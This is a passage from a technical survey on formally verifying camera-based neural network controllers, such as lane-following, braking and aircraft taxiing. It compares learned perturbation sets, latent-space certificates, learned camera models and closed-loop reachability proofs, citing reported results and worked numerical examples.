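Wong and Kolter prove that a sufficiently well-trained conditional VAE has both properties. For coverage, suppose that the squared error for one pair, averaged over the encoder's cloud, is 0.01. The central region that holds half of the cloud's probability must contain a point with a squared error of at most 0.02, because otherwise this region alone would contribute more than 0.01 to the average. The penalty on the divergence then limits how large R has to be for S(x) to include that point.

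The theorem assumes, but doesn't guarantee, that the error is small. For fog unlike any in the training pairs, the error may be large, and the limit on the coverage distance is then equally large. The theorems also put no limit on the worst image in the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that has a narrow spike. As the spike gets taller and narrower, the average error approaches zero while the maximum grows without limit. A learned set for driving could therefore contain an image in which the lane has moved, which would make a good controller fail verification.

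One experiment used CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of severe corruption, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. On test images, the mean squared error was 0.005 for the closest image found in the set and 0.029 for a random one. If color values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to about 18 of the 255 intensity steps. Another experiment used photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and the closest image found had an error of 0.006. Errors of this size may be acceptable for weather and lighting, but they would hide a faint adversarial pattern.

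R is the largest distance between the encoder's mean and μ(x) over a set of held-out pairs, in units of σ(x). For the corruptions this gave a radius of 28, although half of the test images lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The distance depends on the kind of corruption. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out the fog, snow and frost. Reducing R that far to make verification easier therefore removes fog from the set instead of limiting the set to thinner fog.

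Training on the learned sets made a classifier more accurate under attack. Wong and Kolter trained it on the worst images that an attack could find in each set. Under attack at radius 10.2, it classified 55.6% of test images correctly, compared with 17.8% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted images.

Wong and Kolter computed certificates with randomized smoothing, adding the noise to the latent variables instead of the pixels. At the highest noise level, they certified 39% of test images at radius 3.9, but none at 10.2. These certificates would be hard to use in a vehicle because the certified answer is a vote over images generated from the clean image x, and a car in fog receives only the perturbed image x′. Their tasks were classifying small images and labeling the materials in photographs, and they did not test driving controllers.

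### Proofs over learned perturbation sets

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) replace the vote with a deterministic proof. They join the decoder to an ordinary classifier and prove that its answer is correct for every u in the ball. The certificate applies to a classifier that receives the perturbed image directly, as a driving controller would.

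The decoder's last layer makes this difficult because it has one sigmoid per output value, which means 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines, so it may return a false counterexample that lies between the lines but not on the curve. Wu and colleagues then add a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve and exclude that point. They repeat this until the verifier proves the property, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time. Refining every sigmoid from the start was much slower. With one pair of networks and generated fog, they could prove an average radius of 0.219 with linear bounds alone, 0.273 with splitting and 0.287 with the added bounds.

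The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images they certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Perturbation | R = 0.1 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For handwritten digits under shear, which slants the digit, the number fell from 76 to 4 to 0. The remaining images may be refuted or undecided.

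The ball is centered on the model's average fog for an image, not on the clear image, and R is measured in standard deviations. If a single latent variable described all fog, only 8% of the model's random fog images would lie within R = 0.1 and 38% within R = 0.5. With more variables, the shares would be smaller. A certificate for R = 0.1 therefore covers slight variations of average fog, not the whole range from clear air to dense fog. The same R also doesn't mean the same strength for blur and fog, since σ(x) differs between models and between images.

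Wu and colleagues also give a good reason to prefer proofs to tests on generated images. Two digit classifiers trained in different ways had almost the same accuracy on sheared digits (78.7% and 79.5%), but at R = 0.1 the verifier certified 37% of the tested images for the first and 74% for the second.

VNN-COMP adopted the shear problem as a benchmark, described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). In both years, the benchmark involved only handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet.

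*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) verifies a line segment in latent space instead of a ball. Its method, GCert, adjusts a generative model so that moving in one latent direction continuously changes one property of the image without changing the others. All strengths of that change then lie on the segment, which leaves the verifier with one free variable and avoids the dependence on a radius. However, the segment contains real fog only if the generator has learned to produce it.

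Wu and colleagues also note that collecting training data can be expensive, for example when it requires recording the same street at different times of day. A simulator avoids this cost and, like Ghalan and colleagues' segments, keeps the viewpoint identical within each pair.

### Running the encoder backward

All these proofs concern images that a decoder generates. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, by Harleen Hanspal and Alessio Lomuscio, removes the decoder from the proof.

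They divide the network into early layers P and final layers T, so that F(x) = T(P(x)). Then they attach an encoder E to the output of the early layers and train it, together with a decoder, as a VAE. The encoder must be invertible, so that each latent value corresponds to exactly one set of features. In most of their experiments, a single fully connected layer with an invertible activation was enough. For any image x,

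$$z=E(P(x))\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(x)=T(E^{-1}(z)).$$

The verifier bounds T(E⁻¹(z)) over a region of the latent space. These bounds hold for every camera image whose encoding lies in that region and need no allowance for reconstruction error. The decoder is needed only for training and for turning counterexamples into images.

An invertible encoder can't reduce the number of dimensions, so the latent space is as large as the layer where the encoder attaches. In the experiments it had between 32 and 1,024 dimensions. The VAE also can't learn to represent a variation that the early layers have already discarded.

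Hanspal and Lomuscio compared this with the usual chain of decoder and network on a classifier of faces. Each of 100 properties required the classifier to give the same answer along a segment between the encodings of two images. With a fairly deep decoder, the verifier proved 64 properties, refuted 29 and left 7 undecided. An average proof took 22 seconds. With a still deeper decoder, it proved none. With the invertible encoder and 32 latent variables, it proved 99, in 0.4 seconds each. On larger images, they varied the encoder so that the reconstruction error ranged from 0.23 to 0.04, and the number of proofs hardly changed (95, 96 and 96).

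The high success rate is partly trivial, because in the 99% case the verified part contained only one layer of 64 activation units. If that part were exactly linear, every steering command along a segment would lie between the commands at its two ends, so checking a property would only require running the network on two images. When the verified part included more layers, the verifier proved between 88 and 94 of the 100 properties.

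Segments also lose much of the method's main advantage, because the exact guarantee covers hardly any real images. The encoding of a real camera image almost never lies exactly on a line through a 32-dimensional space. Covering real images requires a region with some thickness in every direction. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent variables vary, they could prove fewer than 10% of the properties, even with a radius of 0.01.

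They estimate how much of the intended variation a segment captures by encoding images with intermediate poses and measuring how far the encodings lie from the segment. For a driving network, an engineer could encode recorded foggy frames and count how many of the encodings fall inside the verified region. PilotNet's three fully connected layers would be a natural place to attach the encoder.

### Latent variables with physical meaning

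The latent variables of a conditional VAE that represent fog are learned, so a latent radius of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular visibility. Akinwande and colleagues instead train an image generator with a physical quantity as its latent variable. The generator takes the vehicle's state s and a condition z and produces the image the camera would record. They call it a stochastic world model and use it for closed-loop proofs about emergency braking.

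In the color version of the braking scene, s consists of the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and z is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The model generates an image in four steps:

1. A linear layer turns s into 32 coarse feature maps of 4 by 4 values.
2. Three upsampling stages double the resolution each time, ending with eight feature maps of 32 by 32 values. The sun has played no part so far.
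3. The latent variable rescales and shifts each feature map, and a convolution combines them into a color image.
4. The latent variable rescales and shifts each color channel, and a tanh, an S-shaped curve, limits the values.

The rescaling in steps 3 and 4 has the form

$$h'=(1+\gamma(z))\,h+\beta(z),$$

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. Each feature map or color channel gets one γ and one β for all its pixels. The state therefore determines where things are, and the sun mainly changes how they look. At a fixed state, every color value before the final tanh is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude. This suits brightness and color better than shadows, which move as the sun rises. The model can only imitate that movement by fading between its eight feature maps.

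The team chose these operations because verifiers can bound them. Linear layers and convolutions need no approximation, and straight lines enclose each ReLU and tanh. The remaining operation is the product γ(z)h, in which both factors vary. If γ lies between γ₁ and γ₂ and h between h₁ and h₂, then (γ − γ₁)(h − h₁) can't be negative, which gives

$$\gamma h\ \ge\ \gamma_1 h+h_1\gamma-\gamma_1 h_1 .$$

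The right-hand side is linear in γ and h. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, known as the McCormick relaxation. Its largest error is a quarter of the product of the ranges of γ and h, so halving both ranges divides this error by four.

The team recorded 13,056 training frames in CARLA, along with the state and the sun's altitude for each. Training took about 30 seconds. They compared the model with published *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), image generators trained together with a second network that learns to tell their images from real ones. The table gives results on held-out frames. The pixel error is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

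| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, color | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft taxiing | GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Aircraft taxiing | world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |

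The color comparison gives the world model an advantage, because it received the true sun altitude of each frame while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range. The grayscale model had no such information and still scored much higher than its GAN. But the braking GANs' training images are unpublished, and if they came from other simulator settings, the difference in settings would also lower the GANs' scores.

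The physical variable makes the certificate easier to interpret, because anyone can check whether the sun's altitude is between 0 and 20 degrees, but can't check whether GAN noise is within a given range. But the color model varies only the sun's altitude, with no fog, rain or blur. It generates a single image for each combination of state and sun altitude, so it leaves out every other difference between frames. Adding fog density as a second variable would be simple in principle, but would require new simulator runs that cover combinations of sun and fog. All the braking frames are simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces.

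Camera position can serve as a physical variable too. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a Gaussian splat scene, which reconstructs a place from photographs using many soft colored blobs, and computes lower and upper limits on the image over a continuous range of camera positions and directions. These limits can be loose when the order of the blobs by distance is uncertain. A verifier given only the limits for each pixel would also have to treat the pixels as independent, as in a pixel ball. Camera position also describes the vehicle's state rather than a perturbation, since a different viewpoint may require a different command.

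### A pixel ball around every generated image

None of these latent variables represents an arbitrary adversarial pattern. The remaining option is to add a pixel ball of radius r to every image that the decoder generates and verify

$$F(D(z)+e)\in A\qquad\text{for all } z\in C \text{ and all } e \text{ with } |e_i|\le r.$$

This covers every camera image that differs from some generated image by at most r in each pixel. To cover attacks that change each pixel by up to ε, r must be at least the largest reconstruction error plus ε. The proof then applies to camera images directly, without the assumption that reconstruction hardly changes the command.

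In the three-pixel example for left-hand bends, F(D(z) + e) equals −2z − e₁ + e₂ + 4e₃. With z between 0.1 and 0.4, the largest possible command is −0.2 + 6r, so the controller provably never steers right for r up to 0.033. Covering the perturbation that raises the third pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 requires r = 0.1, which raises the largest command to 0.4. The verifier then finds the failure that it missed with the clean decoder. But the enlarged set also contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the clean image of a straight road, so even a robust controller can't pass if it has to steer left in that image.

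With eight latent variables and an 80-by-64 image, the verifier now has 5,128 free numbers. It can still split the eight latent ranges and use linear bounds for the rest:

$$F(D(z)+e)\ \le\ \sum_i a_i z_i+b+r\sum_j|w_j| .$$

Splitting the latent ranges tightens the first part but does little to reduce the last term, which sums the controller's sensitivity to all 5,120 pixels. For the linear controller with weights of 0.001 and −0.001, that term is 5.12r. Keeping it within a steering tolerance of 0.012 limits r to 0.0023, which is less than one intensity step.

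Reconstruction errors are far larger than that. The largest error in a set of images is at least the root mean square error, so r would have to be at least 0.118, or 30 intensity steps, to cover all the held-out color braking frames, before allowing for any attack. Neurify's steering proofs failed at 8 steps. Until decoders are much more accurate, proofs that use a ball large enough to cover their errors will probably fail for most useful controllers.

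The pixel ball is hard to learn because independent changes to the pixels have no common structure that a shorter list of numbers could describe. Wong and Kolter trained a conditional VAE on handwritten digits with pixel noise of up to 0.3. Even with 784 latent variables, one per pixel, the closest generated image had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for a model with 128 variables that learned to rotate, scale and shift the digits.

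An engineer can instead place the ball around a recorded frame, which has no reconstruction error, and use all of r for the attack. The proof then no longer covers the roads between the recorded frames.

### Comparing the options

The table includes SEVIN's retrained VAE because it is the only one of these methods that researchers have used to verify a steering controller.

| Method | What a proof covers | Data needed | Main cost |
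|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained VAE | Generated clean and perturbed views for a group of steering commands | Clean frames and a way to perturb them | A separate VAE for each perturbation and level |
| Conditional VAE | Generated perturbations of one recorded frame | Matching clean and perturbed frames | One proof per frame, with small radii so far |
| Invertible encoder | All camera images whose encodings lie in the region | Images that show the variation, usually with labels | Fast on segments, but few proofs on full regions |
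| Physical latent variables | Generated views for a range of vehicle states and conditions | Simulator runs with each condition recorded | New runs for every added condition |
| Pixel ball around generated images | All camera images within r of a generated one | The decoder's data, plus test frames for choosing r | Thousands of free dimensions |

For fog or darkness, an engineer should also consider Ghalan and colleagues' segment of blends between a clear and a degraded frame, which requires the same kind of matching frames as a conditional VAE but no training. A conditional VAE is worth training only if its images are closer to thin-fog frames than the blends are. An engineer can easily test this with a simulator that renders intermediate fog densities, by measuring the distance from each rendered frame to the nearest blend and to the nearest image in the VAE's learned set.

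## Verifying the closed loop with a learned camera model

To prove that a car stays in its lane or stops in time, a verifier needs a model of what the camera records from each position. Many researchers use a *learned camera model*, a generative network that replaces the camera in the proof. It maps the vehicle's state, sometimes with latent variables, to an image. Such a proof bounds the vehicle's position directly, so it needs neither a steering tolerance nor an average over the route.

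### From one set of states to the next

Let s be the vehicle's state (for example, its distance from an obstacle and its speed), g the camera model, F the controller and f the equations of motion. One step of the closed loop is

$$s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\ F(g(s_t,z_t))\big),\qquad z_t\in Z,$$

where Z is the allowed range of the latent variables. The proof starts from a set S₀ of possible states and repeats four steps:

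1. Bound the images that g generates for all states in Sₜ and all latent values in Z.
2. Bound the commands that F gives for those images.
3. Apply the equations of motion to get a set Sₜ₊₁ that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that Sₜ₊₁ contains no unsafe state, such as a collision.

If Sₜ contains every state the vehicle can be in at step t, then Sₜ₊₁ does the same for the next step, so the proof holds for as many steps as the verifier computes. If a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, the vehicle can never leave it, and the proof holds indefinitely.

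Small errors in the bounds accumulate over time. Suppose the state is the car's offset p from the lane center, and each command halves it, so the next offset is p − 0.5p. If p lies between −1 and 1 meter, the correction 0.5p lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that treats the two ranges as independent bounds the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5, because it includes a car at 1 meter that steers as if it were at −1. After ten steps, it bounds the offset at about 58 meters from the lane center, while the true maximum is about 1 millimeter.

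Splitting the range into 100 cells of width 0.02 helps, because the same calculation then gives a next offset between −0.51 and 0.51, close to the true ±0.5.

### An aircraft's taxiing camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A camera on the right wing records the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ from the image. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Each input image is grayscale and has only 128 pixels (8 by 16).

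The team trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, then trained a smaller network with four hidden layers to imitate it, because their verifier couldn't handle the original. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables. They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each. They used these angles to determine which cells the aircraft could reach next.

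They proved that an aircraft that starts within 10 meters of the center line, with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof was inconclusive for some states in which the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outward, where it probably has no room to turn.

The latent variables represent differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the center line is in view. All the images come from one 200-meter stretch, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The team also chose to cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced artifacts near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent square from the proof. The cut was reasonable, since they found it hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training images, but it wasn't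 based on any property of the runway.

### Joining several steps into one network

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two causes of the growing error. *One-step error* comes from bounding the command separately from the state, as in the offset car example. *Multi-step error* comes from rounding each new set outward to whole grid cells.

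To reduce one-step error, they compose the camera model, the controller and the equations of motion, and bound the next state directly. In the example, the verifier would then treat p − 0.5p as 0.5p. To reduce multi-step error, they *unroll* the loop by joining several copies of this composed network, so that rounding happens only after two or three steps.

On the taxiing problem, the older method produced a final set of reachable states with 661 cells. Composition alone reduced this to 383, and adding two-step unrolling reduced it to 240. Composition wasn't straightforward because the equations of motion contain a tangent, and α,β-CROWN's first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. They instead used a slower exact verifier for the network and approximated the motion by linear equations with an allowance for the error.

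They also introduced a braking benchmark, in which a car approaching a stopped vehicle has to stop before the distance between them reaches zero. The state is this distance, up to 60 meters, and the car's speed, up to 30 meters per second. The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 meters by 0.3 meters per second. The controller sends 20 commands per second.

Without unrolling, the method couldn't prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 meters from the obstacle. At 0.3 meters per second, the car moves 1.5 centimeters in one step, which can take it just into the next cell. After rounding, the method must allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, up to 0.6 meters closer, and again moving at up to 0.3 meters per second. After a hundred such steps, the calculated set reaches the obstacle, although the simulated car would stop within 3 centimeters.

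At 20 commands per second, unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Random simulations found a collision from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided. Reducing the rate to 10 commands per second left 7.4% undecided, and reducing it to 5 left 3.5%, although the car collided from slightly more cells. Most of the undecided cells at the highest rate were therefore undecided because the proof method was weak, not because the controller was.

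The camera model for this benchmark has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Nobody knows how much fog, darkness or blur that range represents, if any.

### Deciding every cell of the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells of the grayscale benchmark with the same camera model. For each cell, their procedure tries several methods in turn:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts and latent values. A single collision marks the whole cell as unsafe, although it may also contain safe states.
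2. Compute the sets of reachable states forward in time, from one step to the next.
3. Tighten the bounds by tuning the slopes of the linear relaxation and splitting the cell into as many as 36 parts (144 for three of the grayscale cells).
4. Unroll several steps.
5. Work backward from a collision to find the states that could still lead to one, and show that the forward sets avoid them at some step.

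With the backward calculation, a proof doesn't have to follow the car until it stops. In this benchmark, the car decelerates at 2.53 meters per second squared even when the controller doesn't brake. If the forward sets show that the car is at least 25 meters away and no faster than 10 meters per second, it will stop in about 20 meters whatever the controller does next.

They also applied the procedure to a color version of the benchmark, using their own camera model, whose only latent variable is the sun's altitude. The table shows how many cells each method decided.

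| Method | Verdict | Grayscale | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | unsafe | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward sets | safe | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tuning and splitting | safe | 551 | 156 |
| Unrolling | safe | 3 | 0 |
| Backward calculation | safe | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| None | undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

Unrolling made almost no difference here, though Cai and colleagues' proofs on this benchmark depended on it. Akinwande and colleagues don't know why. It may be because they don't round their forward sets to the grid after every step, so there is little of the error that unrolling was designed to reduce.

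The grayscale proofs took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided. The color proofs have taken 550 GPU-hours so far. The team hasn't yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided color cells, and estimates that deciding the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. It doesn't claim that its proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

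The percentage of cells decided makes these results look stronger than they are, because in many cells the controller makes no difference. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in about

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}+0.025\,v$$

meters, where the second term comes from the time step of 0.05 seconds. With a = 2.53, the deceleration without braking, about 3,800 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes. With a = 7.93, the deceleration at full braking, about 3,300 cells contain states from which no controller could stop in time. Only about 2,900 cells depend on the controller and its camera.

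By this count, Cai and colleagues proved fewer cells safe than a calculation that ignores the camera would. The complete grayscale result is much more informative, because it includes at least 2,700 cells that are safe only because the controller brakes. For the color version, if the decided cells include all those where the controller makes no difference, the procedure has decided a little under 40% of the remaining cells, compared with over 80% of all cells.

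The color result is also for a modified controller. The original estimates distance from the image using a network with attention layers, which are difficult to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 meters, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

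They describe the color benchmark as previously unsolved, which is true at 20 commands per second. At 10 per second, Cai and colleagues had already decided 92% of the cells with an attention-based controller and a GAN.

### The dispute over latent variables

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, by Yuang Geng and colleagues, argues that a camera model for verification should have no latent variables. Their deterministic world model generates exactly one 96-by-96 grayscale image for each vehicle state, so the verifier doesn't have to consider image variation that the camera never produces.

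They train it with two penalties. One is the pixel error, with extra weight on pixels that affect the controller when covered up. The other is the squared difference between the controller's commands for the generated and the real image, similar to the penalty suggested earlier for preserving faint patterns in a VAE. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, this penalty reduced the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018. On their braking task, it made almost no difference. When they gave the command penalty a very large weight, the images got worse and the model fitted the particular controller instead of the camera.

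The table compares the model with a GAN that has two latent variables, on two-second braking runs. The safety margin combines the distance to the other car with a requirement to stop within 3.5 meters of it.

| Average on the braking task | GAN with latents | Deterministic model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Error in the braking command (0 to 1) | 0.123 | 0.025 |
| Deviation from the real trajectory, as a share of the state range | 5.3% | 4.5% |
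| Width of the proved range for the safety margin | 1.83 m | 0.48 m |

The proved range is almost four times as wide with latent variables as without them. Without latent variables, the simulated trajectories are hardly any closer to the real ones, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The main advantage of omitting latent variables in this task is therefore tighter bounds.

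Geng and colleagues also tried to cover a range of brake strengths and base decelerations, which gave the starting set four dimensions. Even the best of the eight splitting strategies they compared left 55.55% of this set undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the others left between 61% and 96%. They had far less computing time than Akinwande and colleagues, so the two groups' percentages aren't comparable.

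Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model is easier to verify only because it has no variation to bound. It generates one image per state, so proofs that use it don't cover changes in light or weather. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large lighting variations.

Both teams object to latent variables without physical meaning, so they disagree less than it seems. For a fixed scene under constant light, a deterministic model is the better choice, because any other model adds images that never occur. A proof about perturbed images needs at least one variable for the perturbation. Using the sun's altitude avoids Geng and colleagues' main complaint, because its range has a clear meaning. Neither team has compared a physical latent variable with no latent variable on the same task, so it isn't known how much the variable would loosen the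 bounds.

An engineer could also add a perturbation to a deterministic model without retraining it. For brightness, the verifier would bound

$$F\big(\operatorname{clip}(g(s)+b)\big),\qquad b\in[-0.2,\,0.2],$$

which adds only one free number per step. Weighted averages of several blur kernels would work in the same way. This covers only perturbations with a good formula, and neither team's proofs include it.

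### Lane-following controllers trained for verification

The braking proofs start from a controller that is already trained. Verification may be easier if the controller is trained to have tight bounds. Ma's master's thesis, *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (2024), combines such certified training with a generator that links vehicle states to images. It also proposes an architecture with several controllers to obtain stronger safety guarantees, and tests the approach in CARLA.

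*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops the training further, starting with a controller that already drives well. From a given starting position, a verifier computes limits on how far left and right the car could be after K steps, for all latent values. Training reduces these limits while keeping the controller's commands close to the correct ones. K starts small and increases gradually, and training returns more often to starting positions that are hard to verify.

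Their camera model has ten latent variables between −1 and 1, which are meant to capture lighting, road texture and surroundings. The CARLA training images come from several towns and environmental conditions. The proof covers every combination of latent values at every step, but only for a random sample of starting positions. If the verifier proves |V| of N sampled positions safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting positions that are safe is at least

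$$\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With the paper's 2,000 positions and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.03, so even if every sampled position passes, the guarantee is that 97% of starting positions are safe. A 3% allowance is large for a car that starts many trips, but more samples would reduce it. In exchange for accepting this allowance, the verifier doesn't have to cover a whole grid of states.

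The new training gave higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than three other safe-training methods, and the controllers still drove well. For lane following, "safe" meant staying within 1 meter of the lane center. The images were grayscale and 8 by 16 pixels, so they couldn't show fine detail such as a small adversarial pattern.

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that would extend the guarantee to real camera images by adding a ball around every generated image, large enough to contain the closest camera image. They don't mention adding this ball to the bounds when they describe their experiments, so the reported probabilities probably apply only to generated images.

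### Camera geometry without a learned generator

If the scene is simple enough, an engineer can calculate the images instead of learning to generate them. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, represent a scene as colored triangles and use the geometry of a pinhole camera to determine which pixel shows each corner. Ignoring the vertical direction, a corner at sideways position x and depth z ahead of the camera appears in pixel

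$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ell\,(x-x_{\text{cam}})}{w\,z}\right\rfloor,$$

where ℓ is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Because of the rounding, a small camera movement usually leaves the image unchanged. Habeeb and colleagues divide the space around the vehicle into regions within which the camera records the same image. The controller gives the same command throughout a region, so they can run it once per region instead of bounding the network's output. They tested this on a simulated drone that follows a road. The basic method worked in scenes of around 100 triangles, and a version that refines a coarse approximation could handle more complex scenes.

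The regions can be very small. For the 1,920-pixel-wide camera in the example, moving the camera 3.7 millimeters sideways shifts a corner 10 meters away by one pixel. With 80 pixels across the same view, the camera would have to move 9 centimeters. The image changes whenever any corner in view crosses into another pixel, so a detailed street scene would have an enormous number of regions. The method also assumes that the camera always points in the same direction, but a car's camera rotates when the car turns.

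The proof includes no perturbations, because the image depends only on the drone's position. A fixed perturbation would be easy to add, since identical images remain identical after the same blur. For a range of blur strengths, a verifier would again have to bound the network's output, but with only one free number, the blur strength, in each region. Independent noise in each pixel would remove the method's advantage.

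*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead divides the image into objects. Each object has its own mask and moves according to the state. In one task, a robot has two connected arms. The image of the upper arm rotates with its joint, while the image of the lower arm rotates and also shifts with the end of the upper arm. For every pixel of each object, the method computes lower and upper limits that are linear in these movements, then layers the objects to get limits for the whole image. A verifier passes these limits through the controller and the equations of motion.

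This method gives guaranteed bounds on the real images, which a learned generator does not, as long as the objects move in the stated way. They do in the simple drawings used for the three control tasks. This condition would be harder to meet on a road, where nearby markings grow and shift much more than distant ones as the car moves forward.

The general formula in Estornell and colleagues' paper also allows each pixel value p to become ψp + φ, which represents changes in contrast and brightness. But they consider only spatial movement, so their closed-loop proofs cover uncertainty about objects' positions, not their appearance.

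### Conditions that change at every step

In the proofs with latent variables, the conditions can change freely from one frame to the next. The color braking proof therefore covers a sun that jumps between the horizon and directly overhead 20 times a second. Allowing such changes is cautious, because a proof for every sequence of conditions also holds for every constant condition. But the proof may fail for a controller that is safe in any realistic light, as happened with Ghalan and colleagues' sequences of fog strengths along a road.

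If a controller overcorrects, changing light can push the car farther from the center than constant light does. Suppose the car's next offset is −0.5p + 0.1z, where p is its current offset in meters and z is a lighting condition between −1 and 1. If z stays at 1, a car that starts in the center moves 0.1 meters to one side and then settles at 0.067 meters. If z alternates between 1 and −1 at each step, the size of the offset approaches 0.2 meters. A proof that allows z to change at every step would therefore fail for a limit of 0.15 meters, although the car never exceeds 0.1 meters in constant light.

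In reality, the sun's altitude changes by at most 0.05 degrees during the 12 seconds of the braking benchmark. A verifier could therefore treat the altitude as a constant part of the vehicle's state, as Geng and colleagues already do for the car's brake strength and base deceleration. The simplest version would divide the sun's range into nine 10-degree bands and run a separate proof for each. This requires up to nine proofs per cell, but each has a much smaller set of images to bound.

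The result would no longer cover sudden changes in light, such as shadows under trees or the entrance to a tunnel. Free variation is closer to what the camera records in these cases, so an engineer would need a separate variable for them that can change at every step.

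## Checking what a certificate covers

A certificate built on a latent model or a learned camera model holds for generated images. The recipient has to find out how closely those images match the camera's and what the controller does where they differ. Five checks help with this, and they require the controller, the generator, the certified region C and some *held-out* frames, which are perturbed camera images not used to train any network or to choose C.

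The held-out frames should include views that the verifier skipped. Ghalan and colleagues' networks steer five times a second, but their verifier uses only every eighth frame, so its camera positions are about 14 meters apart. The seven frames between consecutive positions would make a good test set.

### Distance to the nearest decoded image

For each held-out frame x′, gradient descent from several starting points searches C for the latent value z whose image D(z) is closest to x′. The search may stop too early and overstate the distance. Running the same search on images decoded from random points of C tests for this, because the distances it finds should be close to zero.

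If perturbed frames lie much farther from the decoder range than clean ones, the certificate doesn't cover the perturbation. Similar distances are not enough to pass, however, because a faint perturbation adds little to an already large reconstruction error. Where each perturbed frame x′ has a clean partner x, the tester can measure how much of the change the decoder reproduces:

$$\frac{\langle D(z')-D(z),\;x'-x\rangle}{\|x'-x\|^2},$$

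where D(z) and D(z′) are the decoded images nearest to x and x′. The result is 1 if the decoder reproduces the whole perturbation and 0 if it reproduces none of it. In the three-pixel example, (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) is the nearest decoded image to both the clean frame and the perturbed one. The result is therefore 0, although the perturbed frame is only 0.1 away from the decoder range.

With a learned camera model, the tester can generate an image for the recorded vehicle state and compare it directly with the camera's image. Pixel error alone can mislead here too. The GAN for the grayscale braking scene had nearly the same pixel error as Akinwande and colleagues' world model, but it reproduced little more than the scene's average brightness.

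### Commands for the two images

The next step is to run the controller on x′ and on its nearest decoded image, then compare the difference between the two commands with the certificate's margin. If the proved range is −0.08 to 0.09 and the limit is ±0.10, the margin is 0.01. If the commands differ by more than that, the proof doesn't guarantee that the command on x′ is within the limit. This check is possible only if the supplier discloses the proved range instead of just reporting "holds".

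A controller can issue different commands for similar images. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, camera models for a hill-climbing car were trained with and without a penalty on command errors. The model trained without the penalty had slightly lower squared pixel error (0.0023 against 0.0029), but its trajectories deviated from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for the model trained with it.

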